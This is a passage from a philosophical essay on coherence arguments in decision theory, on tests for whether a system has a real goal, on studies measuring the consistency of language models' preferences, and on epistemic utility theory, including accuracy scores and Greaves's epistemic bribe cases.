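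Getting closer to the ideal in one respect can also make things worse. Suppose Nora underestimates how long she takes to pack and overestimates how long the taxi takes to reach the station. The errors cancel, so she catches her train. If she corrects only her estimate of the taxi ride, her beliefs will be more accurate, but she will start missing trains.

Kim's alternative begins with the local demand that the judgements someone uses in a particular decision fit together, relative to the goals at stake in it. A man who prefers seafood when planning a holiday and steak when ordering lunch hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Kim then uses these local demands to explain how decisions should fit together across a life, and treats rationality as a matter of degree. For example, a man who is saving for a house might compare mortgage rates to a tenth of a per cent but spend far more than the difference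 on lunches he barely enjoys. His choices conflict relative to that goal, and he would be more rational if he brought them into line, even if his preferences about unrelated things remained inconsistent.

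## When a utility function describes a real goal

All these theories start from an agent's preferences, but an observer usually has to infer those from behaviour. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that if an "outcome" can be a whole history of the world, any behaviour fits some utility function. In that case, showing that something maximises expected utility doesn't show that it has a goal.

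### A utility function for a twitching robot

One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches. Suppose a timer jerks its arm once a second and nothing else affects the arm. Let a history H be a complete record of everything that happens, from beginning to end, and define:

U(H) = 1 if everything the robot does in H is what its wiring produces in those circumstances, and U(H) = 0 otherwise.

The robot can do only what its wiring produces, so every history it could bring about scores 1. Its expected utility is therefore 1, whatever the probabilities of events outside its control. No history scores more than 1, so the twitching robot maximises expected utility. A robot that reached out to catch a falling vase would score 0.

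This doesn't mean Shah's robot wants to twitch. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would guard its battery and stop people from unplugging it. If someone unplugs Shah's robot, the arm stops, and U assigns that history the maximum utility because the arm did what its wiring produces without a current.

The same construction works for a rock, or for the customer who pays to go in circles between pizzas. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, applies it to a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are histories, he may value round trips at more than $150. On the formalist view, which treats utility as a summary of preferences, none of these descriptions is false, but we learn nothing from them that we didn't already know from watching the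 behaviour.

### Fixing the outcomes in advance

If outcomes are snapshots of the world at a single moment, the traveller looks foolish again, because he has paid $150 to be in San Francisco when he could have stayed there. Ngo objects that this view of outcomes excludes goals that people really have. For example, an author may want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. No snapshot can show whether she has succeeded, because records of earlier readers may be lost or false. Similarly, a musician who wants to play a whole song would not be satisfied with playing the last note and falsely remembering the rest.

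Even treating outcomes as snapshots doesn't rule out the circular trip. The traveller comes back a little older and with new memories, so he is never in exactly the same state twice. People normally ignore such differences, but an agent could care about them without violating any theorem. Ngo has since lost confidence in his exact definitions of the two kinds of outcome, though he stands by the broad argument.

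Wentworth and Lorell (2024) reply in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* that coherence concerns utility "over some specific stuff", and that it has real content once we specify the stuff. In their theorem, the agent always knows the current state of its world, the result of each action is certain, and only the final state has value.

Suppose the twitching robot is on a trolley that it could drive into the kitchen, the hall or the bedroom, and that only its final room matters. It never drives anywhere. Starting in the kitchen, it stays there although it could have reached the hall, so if its behaviour is the best possible, the kitchen must be at least as valuable as the hall. Starting in the hall, it stays there too, so the hall must be at least as valuable as the kitchen. The same goes for the bedroom:

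V(kitchen) = V(hall) = V(bedroom)

So twitching is optimal only for a robot that values all the rooms equally. The behaviour of a robot that drives to the kitchen from wherever it starts fits a function that gives the kitchen the highest value. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a policy is optimal only for uniform values if and only if conflicting choices like the twitching robot's link all the final states together. Their argument doesn't rely on a trader exploiting the agent.

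The result requires evidence from several starting points. If we watched the twitching robot for only one day, and it started and ended in a kitchen, we could still conclude that it loves kitchens. The result also depends on giving no value to anything that happens before the final state. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if we allow rewards at earlier steps, every policy is optimal for some set of rewards. A similar problem arises if each final state contains a permanent record of the whole day, because every route then leads to a different final state. The proof also fails if the agent can't see the whole current state, and outside toy examples it usually can't.

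### Who decides what the outcomes are

The theorem about rooms has content because somebody decided that only the final room mattered. The same difficulty arises in judging whether people are rational. Maurice, the traveller in John Broome's example, escaped a circle of preferences by counting staying at home as two outcomes, depending on which trip he had refused. But Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, applies the same device to a much less reasonable circle. Herb wants only a high return on his investments, yet he prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, his preferences form a perfectly good ranking:

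Fiat (over Renault) ≻ Renault ≻ Volkswagen ≻ Fiat (over Volkswagen)

Broome's remedy lets reason restrict which differences a person may care about, which is awkward for anyone who, like Hume, thinks that reason never condemns a preference taken by itself. James Dreier tried to help the Humean by proposing that Maurice's distinction is genuine if it shows up in his own other preferences. These include preferences about choices that could never arise, such as whether he would rather stay at home after refusing Rome than go mountaineering.

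Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, invents a character who fails this test but seems no less reasonable than Maurice. Mauricette makes the same three choices, but she loves skiing and turns down Rome only because being there when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She would rather go to the mountains than stay at home, whatever else she had refused. Mamou thinks decision theory assumes a description that already includes everything relevant to the agent, so a separate theory has to judge that description.

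Filipović doubts that any general rule for telling outcomes apart will work. Suppose Maurice would feel silly watching a documentary about mountains after refusing to climb one. If that feeling makes staying at home a different outcome, it's hard to see why Herb's hatred of Fiat when compared with Volkswagen doesn't also make for a different outcome. Filipović suggests giving up the finer descriptions of outcomes and accepting that preferences must be transitive only in some kinds of decision.

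An observer who only wants to know whether something has a goal needs less than Broome was looking for. He can choose any list of outcomes, reasonable or not, as long as he chooses it before seeing the behaviour and doesn't change it afterwards. If the list of rooms fits the robot's choices only when every room has the same value, he learns that the robot isn't trying to reach a room. It may still be pursuing something he left off the list.

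A machine's training history may suggest what to put on the list. Defenders of the coherence arguments often reply to Shah that training which scores a system on its results will weed out systems that go in circles. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour, but argues that processes which make agents more coherent rarely produce twitching ones. This is plausible, but the conclusion now rests on a claim about how people build and select machines, which the theorems don't supply. Money pumps also depend on the agent wanting the money. A child who plays shop because she likes the sound of the till will lose toy money on every sale without making a mistake.

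### Three tests for a real goal

One test is *compact description*, which requires the goal to be a shorter account of the behaviour than the behaviour itself. The twitching robot fails because writing down U in full means describing its wiring and then adding a rule that awards a point for obeying it, which takes longer than describing the wiring alone. A chess program passes because the rules of chess and the aim of winning fit on a page and account for its moves in more positions than anyone could list.

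Any machine that responds intelligently to enough different situations must have some compact description. An agent that has made 300 yes-or-no observations could have had any of 2³⁰⁰ histories, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no machine could store a separate response to each history. But the short rule behind the machine's behaviour needn't be a goal. A calculator can multiply numbers that nobody has multiplied before without trying to achieve anything. Conversely, a person's real goals may be very hard to describe briefly.

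Predictive success is a better test. In *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that we can model anything as a maximiser of expected utility, but argues that if it is a good idea for you to model something this way, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to you. Modelling the chess program this way is a good idea because someone who can't guess its next move can still predict that it will beat him. Nobody can use U to predict the twitching robot's behaviour without already knowing what it will do.

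The predictions must also cover new circumstances. A thermostat appears to have the goal of keeping a room warm, but Levine describes what happens when somebody connects its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. As the room gets colder, the thermostat keeps the air conditioner running, which makes the room colder still. An agent that could keep the room warm after any such rewiring would need a model of cause and effect.

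If we already know the agent's goal, this kind of experiment can also reveal its model of the world. In an example of Levine's, a program chooses between two treatments and scores a point for curing the patient. Which treatment works depends on a hidden condition. The experimenter varies the probability of the condition and notes where the program switches treatments. At that probability, both treatments must have the same expected utility for the program, which gives an equation that its implicit beliefs about their effects must satisfy. Levine reports a theorem by Richens and Everitt that extends this method to a large class of agents that choose well under many such changes.

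If we know neither an agent's goal nor its beliefs, we can't infer both from its behaviour alone. A man who walks to a closed café may want coffee and think it is open, or want to be alone and know it is closed. We could tell him it is closed and see if he turns round, but if he keeps walking, he may just not believe us. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour always fits many combinations of a goal and a model of the world.

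A third test is whether an *internal state causes the choices*. The thermostat has such a state, because turning the dial changes the temperature at which it switches the heating on. So does a chess program, because a programmer can make it play to lose by reversing the scores it gives to positions. The state must affect behaviour. Shah imagines a machine with a part that predicts the future accurately but has no influence on what the machine does. A file containing the words "help people" would be just as irrelevant to a robot's goals if no other part of the robot read it.

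| | Compact description | Predictive success | Internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitching robot | No, the function repeats the wiring | No | A timer, but no ranking of outcomes |
| Thermostat | Hardly shorter than its wiring | Yes, until someone rewires it | Yes, the dial setting |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes, within chess | Yes, the scores for positions |

The thermostat shows that having an internal state isn't enough for having a goal in any demanding sense. But finding such a state helps with prediction, since it gives us some reason to expect the same pattern of behavior in untested conditions. A psychological realist, who takes utility to be something in the mind, would also hope to find one. Having a goal is probably a matter of degree, depending on how wide a range of new circumstances the goal lets us predict behavior in.

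### Measuring consistency in language models

A language model is an AI system that learns to continue text from a vast number of examples, and developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) repeatedly made such models choose between statements, then tested whether a single utility function could account for the choices and whether the models valued lotteries at their expected utility. They found that more capable models had more coherent preferences, and concluded that the models form value systems their developers did not program.

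The experimenters fixed the outcomes in advance by choosing the statements, so a consistent result was far from guaranteed. A model that answered at random would rank three statements in a circle a quarter of the time, and with dozens of statements it would almost certainly produce some circles. But a model could also answer consistently by imitating the opinions of one sort of writer, even if those opinions guided nothing else it did.

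The result may also depend on the exact choices. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, systematically varied the forced choices and found that earlier work may have overstated how coherent the models were. Models were less incoherent when they had time to reason before answering. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, warns that a model may also respond differently to the same formal choice if the words change, or even just their order. He would count such reversals as violations. That seems right if the aim is to find a preference between outcomes, because a ranking that changes with the phrasing depends partly on something other than the outcomes.

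Andrews proposes a more systematic way to test models, but reports no experiments of his own. He uses theorems that give the exact conditions under which a finite set of answers fits some probabilities or some utility function. If a model passes one of these tests, its answers meet every requirement that the relevant standard of rationality places on them.

For probabilities, he uses Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of credences is coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it. The score is the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee per pound staked. Nora lost 20p on two £1 tickets because she had credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, so her credences score 0.1. Coherent credences score 0.

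For preferences he uses a theorem of Sydney Afriat's about shopping. Suppose a model has £10 to spend on two occasions:

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | The model buys | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £1 | £2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | £8 |
| Tuesday | £2 | £1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | £8 |

Each day the model pays £10 for one basket when it could have bought the other for £8. No utility function that always favours having more can explain both purchases. Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious the conflict is. Here it is 0.8, because the conflict disappears only if we pretend the model had less than 80% of its money to spend. A score of 1 normally means there is no conflict.

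Andrews describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023) in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, made such choices about risk, time, sharing with others and food. Its average index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people score in comparable experiments. But the tests involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, so the model had few chances to choose inconsistently.

Afriat's test doesn't cover beliefs, so Andrews adds a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito. In this test, a model repeatedly divides money between assets at different prices, and each asset pays out in a different state of the world, such as rain or sunshine. The theorem gives the exact condition under which one set of probabilities and one utility function could explain all the model's choices, assuming extra money never becomes more valuable to the model as it gets richer. Andrews found no published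 test of this kind on language models.

The other evidence he reviews is mixed. In 2026, Tak and colleagues found that models widely violated the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but violated them much less when they reasoned at greater length. Yamin and colleagues asked models for probabilities as well as decisions, and found that the stated probabilities did not fully explain the decisions. Wen found that models became much less consistent in their purchases when told to act as a particular expert, such as an economist. Andrews recommends giving a model one role for each set of questions and testing for consistency only within it. This is sensible, but a good score may then describe the role rather than the model. The same model could pass the test once in the role of a cautious pensioner and again in the role of a reckless gambler, with a different utility function each time.

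*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) instead separates a model's systematic errors from its inconsistent ones. An error is systematic if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and inconsistent if its wrong answers vary between attempts. We would expect an AI that competently pursued the wrong goal to make systematic errors. But the rewired thermostat, which chills the room every time, and a calculator with a faulty key would also make systematic errors.

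Andrews also suggests using his scores in training, to penalise models for contradicting themselves. He stresses that a model with perfect scores could still have terrible beliefs and aims. The training would also make the scores weaker evidence of a goal, because a model might learn to answer questions about shopping consistently without behaving differently elsewhere. To find out whether the answers reflect a goal, researchers would have to test whether the answers predict what the model does in other tasks, or alter the internal state behind them and see whether its choices in those tasks change too.

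## A mind that cares only about having accurate beliefs

Suppose researchers ran tests like these on some mind and found that its only final goal was to have accurate beliefs. This is the first of the four readings of "a rational mind has no goal beyond rationality", and philosophers have an unusually exact theory of what such a mind would believe, called *epistemic utility theory*. Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, explains it by imagining that you choose your beliefs and care only about their epistemic value. You can rationally believe whatever you could rationally choose under those conditions. The options are sets of beliefs instead of actions, but the rules for choosing between them come from ordinary decision theory. On the best-known version, only *accuracy* has epistemic value. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 when the proposition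 is true, or to 0 when it is false.

### Trading truth against error

The simplest case leaves out degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives a true belief a value of R, a false belief a value of −W, and no belief a value of 0. Suppose someone believes both that George Eliot wrote more than six novels and that she wrote fewer than four. These beliefs can't both be true, so the person scores R − W if one is true and −2W if neither is. If W is larger than R, meaning that error is worse than truth is good, both totals are below zero. The person would do better to suspend judgement on both questions, and can work this out without knowing anything about George Eliot.

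Suppose an agent who cares only about accuracy assigns value R to a true belief and −W to a false one. If her credence in a proposition is p, believing it has an expected value of pR − (1 − p)W, which is above zero when p is greater than W/(R + W). This threshold is two thirds when R = 1 and W = 2, and 0.6 when R = 2 and W = 3. Two people who care only about truth and have the same credence of 0.65 can therefore disagree about whether to believe. William James noticed in 1897 that "believe truth" and "shun error" are separate aims, and Pettigrew follows him in thinking that rationality allows different ways of balancing them.

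Under the same scoring, a mind that wanted only truth would sometimes knowingly hold beliefs that could not all be true. Suppose a lottery has ten tickets and one winner, and you believe of each ticket that it will lose. You are certain to have nine true beliefs and one false one, which scores 9R − W, or 7 if R = 1 and W = 2. Suspending judgement on all ten scores 0, so such a mind would hold all ten beliefs.

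### The Brier score

Credences need a finer measure. The most popular is the *Brier score*, named after a meteorologist who proposed it for marking weather forecasts. It is a penalty, so lower is better. For each proposition X, we take the gap between the credence c(X) and the truth value w(X), square it, and add up the results:

B(c, w) = the sum of (w(X) − c(X))² over all the propositions X

(Some writers take the average instead of the sum, which makes no difference when comparing credences in the same propositions.)

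Nora had a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, which cost her 20p when a bookmaker made a Dutch book against her. We can now find fault with her credences without the bookmaker:

| Credences in rain and no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 | 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 |

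Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 are more accurate than hers whatever the weather, so they dominate hers. If she cares only about accuracy, she has no reason to keep her credences.

A graph shows why this always works. Her two credences give a point on the graph, and the truth is at one of two corners, (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it doesn't. Her penalty, the Brier score, is the squared distance from her point to the true corner. Credences that add up to 1 lie on the straight line between the corners. If her point is off that line, moving it perpendicularly onto the line brings it closer to both corners. By Pythagoras's theorem, the penalty falls by the squared distance moved, which here is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

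Nothing dominates a point that is already on the line. To see this, suppose Nora's credence in rain is p and she considers switching to y. She expects a penalty on that proposition of:

p(1 − y)² + (1 − p)y² = p(1 − p) + (y − p)²

This is lowest when y = p, so she expects to do worse with any credence other than her own. Theorists call a measure with this property *strictly proper*. It follows that no other credences are more accurate than hers in every state, because she would then have to expect them to be more accurate.

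These results depend on squaring the gaps. If the penalty were the plain distance from the truth, Nora's credences of 0.6 and 0.6 would get a penalty of 1 whether or not it rained, the same as 0.5 and 0.5, so she could keep her incoherent credences. Plain distance would also reward exaggeration. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain would expect a penalty of 0.42 on that proposition if she kept it, but only 0.3 if she raised it to 1. This is a good reason to reject plain distance, but it also shows that "be accurate" isn't a precise instruction until someone chooses a measure of accuracy.

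### Joyce's theorem

Bruno de Finetti had already proved that, with squared penalties, credences are undominated exactly when they are safe from Dutch books. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce set out to make the argument without relying on money or any particular penalty. He proposed axioms that any reasonable measure of inaccuracy should satisfy. Under one, moving some credences closer to the truth, and none further away, always lowers the penalty. Under another, if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is less inaccurate. He proved that on any measure satisfying his axioms, credences that break the laws of probability are dominated by credences that obey them.

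Later proofs rely on strict propriety instead. Predd and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, work with a finite list of propositions and add up a penalty for each. In this setting, with a continuous and strictly proper penalty:

1. For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate in every state of the world.
2. For a coherent set of credences, no other set is at least as accurate in every state and more accurate in one.

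In *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, Pruss (2021) extended the dominance result to measures that don't simply add up a penalty for each proposition. The restriction to a finite list matters more, because penalties for infinitely many propositions may add up to infinity, and then we can no longer use the totals to distinguish better beliefs from worse. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) argues that a theorem that scored only part of an infinite set of opinions could support some accuracy argument, but not the original one, whose ideal is a state of mind that is accurate as a whole.

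To get from Joyce's theorem to a conclusion about rationality, we also need the principle that a rational agent doesn't stay in a dominated state. This is hard to dispute for an agent that cares only about accuracy. But the conclusion requires only that an agent's credences fit together. Nora would satisfy it with a credence of 0.99 in rain and 0.01 in no rain under a cloudless sky.

### Can anyone measure accuracy without preferences?

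An ordinary utility function gets its numbers from the agent's preferences between lotteries. Joyce and most of his followers want accuracy to be valuable regardless of what anyone prefers, because otherwise their defense of the laws of probability would not be purely epistemic. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2019), in *Epistemic Decision Theory’s Reckoning*, call this attitude "puritanism" and argue that it leaves the theory unable to justify its numerical values for accuracy. For agents to average accuracy, comparisons of accuracy must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler think a puritan can't justify any of them.

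Completeness requires that of any two sets of beliefs, one is more accurate or they are equally accurate. Suppose Alison doubts that most elements are metals but is confident that President Taft wore a handlebar moustache, and Bill is the other way round. Both statements are true. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler compare asking who is closer to the truth to asking how far Berlin is from Paris and London. There are two distances, and we can't combine them into a single answer without knowing what the combined figure is for. To compare Alison with Bill, we need to know how much chemistry matters relative to moustaches, and closeness to the truth doesn't determine that.

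Calling the comparison a tie doesn't help. Suppose Alison has credences of 0.4 in a truth of mechanics and 0.6 in a truth of genetics, while Bill has 0.6 and 0.4. Carole, with 0.4 and 0.61, is more accurate than Alison. If Alison and Bill were tied, Carole would also be more accurate than Bill, but that isn't clear. The choice between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album was similar, since adding a dollar to the egg didn't settle it.

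For transitivity, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler take three truths and three people:

| | Credence in p | Credence in q | Credence in r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alison | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Bill | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Carole | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/8 |

If the more accurate person is the one who is closer to the truth on most of the propositions, Bill beats Alison, Carole beats Bill and Alison beats Carole. The Brier score avoids this cycle by adding up penalties instead of counting wins. It ranks Bill first with 0.875, then Carole with about 1.02 and Alison with about 1.06. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler reply that adding the penalties with equal weights is itself a judgement about which truths matter, and that it violates independence.

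Independence is about lotteries, so applying it to accuracy requires a substitute for a lottery between two states of belief. One suggestion is a state in between. Suppose Alison has credences of 3/4 and 1/4 in two truths, Bill has 1/4 and 1/2, and Carole has 1 and 0. Alison's penalty is 0.625 and Bill's is 0.8125, so Alison is more accurate. If Alison's and Bill's credences each move 96% of the way towards Carole's, Alison's penalty becomes 0.9802 and Bill's 0.9613, so Bill is now more accurate.

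This is the weakest part of Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's case, because a state halfway between two opinions is not a gamble between them. They admit that a lottery with fruit as prizes isn't a fruit. If we instead imagine a 4% chance of having Alison's beliefs and a 96% chance of having Carole's, the average penalty is 0.985. Replacing Alison with Bill raises it to 0.9925, so the gamble with Alison still ranks ahead. They answer that taking the average assumes what the axioms were supposed to establish. That is fair, but then they have shown only that independence needs an argument, not that it fails.

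Under continuity, no state of belief can be infinitely worse than another. Whether this holds depends on how inaccuracy is measured. The Brier penalty for a single proposition can't exceed 1, but a logarithmic penalty, which is also proper, is infinite for someone with a credence of 0 in a true proposition. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler also point out that a state "in between" two others makes sense only if beliefs are already numbers. The traditional reason for thinking they are is that people's bets reveal numbers, but puritans don't want to rely on bets.

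Joyce assumes less in his own argument than this objection implies. Dominance compares penalties one state of the world at a time and never averages them across states, so it doesn't require independence or continuity, although the later proofs use averages to define a proper score. Joyce also grants that accuracy may be too vague for exact numbers. He proposes that a claim about accuracy counts as a fact if it holds on every way of making accuracy exact.

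Suppose that, in Nora's case, an error about "it will rain" counts three times as much as an equal error about "it will not rain". This weighting is odd, but it still gives a strictly proper measure. Her credences of 0.6 and 0.6 now have a penalty of 0.84 if it rains and 1.24 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 dominate hers, with penalties of 0.81 and 1.21. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5, which dominate hers when the errors count equally, no longer do, because their penalty if it rains is 1. If Nora refuses to choose between the equal and unequal weightings, she knows that her credences are defective on each, but no pair of credences dominates them on both.

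Pettigrew's solution is to let each agent adopt any suitable measure of inaccuracy as its own. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler say that "the game is up" if he does, since a personal measure of inaccuracy is just a preference. This seems right as a criticism of puritanism, but a mind that wants only truth can accept it. Such a mind has a preference for truth by definition, and that preference can be complete and give every subject a definite weight. The best reply on its behalf is therefore to give up puritanism and keep the numerical measure of inaccuracy. The objection does show that "wants only truth" does not yet describe a goal. One such mind might put nearly all the weight on physics and another on the facial hair of presidents, and the truth doesn't determine either weighting.

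### The garden of imps

In 2013, Hilary Greaves described a case in which pursuing accuracy leads to an obviously irrational belief. Emily is walking through the Garden of Epistemic Imps, and a child is playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is y, each of the ten will come out to play with a chance of 1 − y/2. All ten will therefore come out if she is certain that there is no child in front of her, while each has a one-half chance of coming out if she is certain that there is one.

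Emily must choose eleven credences, one for each child. The best she can do for the ten in the summerhouse is to match their chance of coming out. If that chance is q, the expected Brier penalty for each is q(1 − q). Her total expected penalty is therefore:

(1 − y)² + 10 × (1 − y/2) × (y/2) = 1 + 3y − 1.5y²

| Credence in the child on the grass | Penalty for that child | Expected penalty for the other ten | Total |
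|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The total is lowest at y = 0. If Emily can bring herself to deny that the child in plain sight is there, her total inaccuracy is 1, all of it from that mistake. If she admits the child is there, her expected total is 2.5. Greaves calls the offer an epistemic bribe, and nobody thinks it would be epistemically rational to accept. Konek and Levinstein (2017) point out in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* that, for any measure of accuracy, someone can devise a version of the case in which accepting the bribe lowers expected inaccuracy.

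Konek and Levinstein reply that Greaves confuses a state of belief with the act of getting into it. They borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, not in the list. If the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the notes. Desires are like the list, and actions are good if they make the world match it. Beliefs are like the notes, which are good if they match the world and no better for making the world match them. Even if God's belief that there is light causes there to be light, the belief has no epistemic value until it is true.

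On their account, a person is epistemically irrational if she prefers some other state of belief to her own, or ought to prefer one given her evidence. An Emily who has taken the bribe is irrational by this standard. Her evidence is that a child is in front of her and that the other ten are certain to come out. Given that evidence, a credence of 1 in all eleven children would have a penalty of 0, while her own state has a penalty of 1, so she ought to prefer the former. If she actually switched, the ten would toss a coin to decide whether to come out, and her expected penalty would be 5, but the account treats this as a drawback of the act of switching, not the state. An Emily who has refused the bribe is rational, because her credences match the chances and she expects every other state to be less accurate than her own.

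Konek and Levinstein don't dispute Greaves's calculation that taking the bribe is the best thing Emily can do if she wants only accuracy. Reading her sister's diary or building a particle accelerator might also be best by that standard, but nobody is epistemically irrational for failing to do those things. Konek and Levinstein treat all such choices as matters of practical rationality.

They use an analogy to explain how accuracy can still be the point of believing well. Suppose you want to give your partner a present that she wants. You could buy her socks and slip her a pill that makes her want socks. This would match the present to her desire more reliably than paying attention to her would, but it is the wrong sort of match.

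### Does the answer work?

Konek and Levinstein get the right verdict about Emily, but not from accuracy alone. An Emily who has taken the bribe is certain that there is no child in front of her and that the other ten will come out, so her expected penalty by her own credences is 0. On a strictly proper measure, a person with coherent credences always expects them to be more accurate than any others. To criticise her, Konek and Levinstein need the further principle that when her credences differ from chances she knows from her evidence, she should use the chances to estimate accuracy. They defend this principle as a way of making the estimates themselves more accurate, and they admit that it gives the wrong answer if the bribe is for false beliefs about the chances. The principle also takes her evidence as given. Emily can be criticised for denying that there is a child on the grass because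 she can see the child, and the Brier score doesn't take into account what she sees.

The blog post *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes* reaches a similar diagnosis by comparing Emily with a character of David Christensen's. He meets an expert on fish at a party and has a device that will replace one of his beliefs about fish with hers. Using it seems fine, even if he loses a few true beliefs when his other beliefs adjust. So giving up some accuracy to gain more isn't always wrong. According to the post, Emily's trade is wrong because her belief would clash with her experience, and the imps' mind-reading is irrelevant. Suppose the bribe instead left her believing, falsely, that she had taken a drug that makes people hallucinate children. Her belief would then fit her experience, but the post still leans towards calling her irrational, perhaps because she has never had any evidence of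 such a drug.

Carr (2019) concludes more generally that accuracy supports the usual rules for credences only if we combine it with a decision theory that isn't consequentialist. Konek and Levinstein insist that their theory is consequentialist, since it ranks states by how accurate they are. But they don't let an agent count accuracy that it brings about by changing the world. A mind whose final goal was accuracy would have no reason to follow this restriction, so it would slip its partner the pill.

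So the answer may rescue epistemic rationality, but it counts against the idea that a perfectly rational mind wants only truth. If truth were Emily's only final goal, she would take the bribe and then be epistemically irrational. To reliably believe what its evidence supported, a mind would have to care about something other than the total accuracy of its beliefs, or form its beliefs without regard to its goals.

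In another of Greaves's cases, Bob is about to leap over a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. If that credence is y, his expected penalty for inaccuracy is y(1 − y), which is 0 when y is 0 or 1. If Bob cared only about accuracy, he would therefore be indifferent between being sure that he will reach the other side and being sure that he will fall. On Konek and Levinstein's test for states, Bob is rational whatever his credence, because it always matches the chance.

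They also accept that in some cases no credence is rational. Suppose Alice's insecure boss is certain to promote her if her credence in being promoted is below one half, and certain not to if it is one half or more. Whatever her credence, she ought to prefer one on the other side of that threshold. This seems tolerable, since the boss has arranged things so that she can't be right. He could likewise undermine her preferences by always giving the better prize to the option she likes less.

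### Truths that nobody wants

A less demanding version of the first reading is that everyone has truth as *one* of their goals, and that epistemic rationality is just good means to it. W. V. Quine described the theory of good belief as engineering, "the technology of truth-seeking". Nora's surprise party, which she would rather not have known about, already made trouble for this view, but Thomas Kelly's main argument needs only indifference. He has no interest in whether the philosopher Bertrand Russell was left-handed. He argues roughly as follows:

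1. If epistemic rationality is a kind of instrumental rationality, someone has a reason to believe a proposition only if believing the truth about it would serve a goal he has.
2. Believing the truth about Russell's handedness would serve none of Kelly's goals.
3. If Kelly stumbles on strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he has a strong reason to believe it.
4. So epistemic rationality is not a kind of instrumental rationality.

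One could resist the second step by finding a goal that Kelly overlooked. Perhaps beliefs aim at truth by their nature, so anyone who has beliefs on a subject aims to get them right. Kelly answers that hearts aim at pumping blood, but having a heart doesn't give a person that aim. The handout *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* adds that the proposal wouldn't cover subjects on which a person has no beliefs yet.

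The truth may also be useful later. Mark Schroeder argued that a mistake about the number of Jupiter's moons might lead to other mistakes, and eventually to one that stopped a woman called Mary from buying new shoes. Hilary Kornblith argued that whatever people want, they have to compare options, even if only two toasters, and so need a reliable way of forming beliefs about the consequences. This is a good reason to have sound habits of belief, but it is a poor explanation of Kelly's reason to believe that Russell was left-handed. That reason seems to come from the evidence about Russell, and would be just as strong if Kelly were sure he would never use the information.

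Other instrumentalists look beyond the goals a person actually has. Michelle Dyke appeals to the goals of the person's social group, and Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen to the goals the person *should* have. Steglich-Petersen holds that evidence alone only permits a belief. On his view, you ought to find out whether your lawn-repair kit is poisoning the environment, so you ought to believe what the evidence supports, but you may ignore the question about Russell's hands. Buckley's *Against Evidential Minimalism* also argues that strong evidence for a claim does not always give you a reason to believe it.

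The most careful of these replies is *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality* (Brössel, Eder and Huber 2014), which compares evidence to a financial reason for buying a lottery ticket. Such a reason exists if the ticket is a good investment, whether or not you want money, but it is a reason *for you* only if you want money. In the same way, evidence about Russell gives anyone a reason to believe, if they want the truth about him. Kelly had objected that it sounds absurd to say "I have overwhelming evidence for this, but no reason to think it is true." Brössel and colleagues reply that this sounds absurd because truth is the default goal of believing, so listeners assume that the speaker has that goal.

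This reply saves the instrumental account by limiting it to what someone should believe if she wants the truth, and Kelly could agree with that. He would add that a person who ignores the evidence about Russell is making a mistake even if she doesn't want the truth. Brössel and colleagues can only say that she is departing from a standard she has no reason to follow. The remaining dispute is whether people who don't care about the standard still have a reason to follow it.

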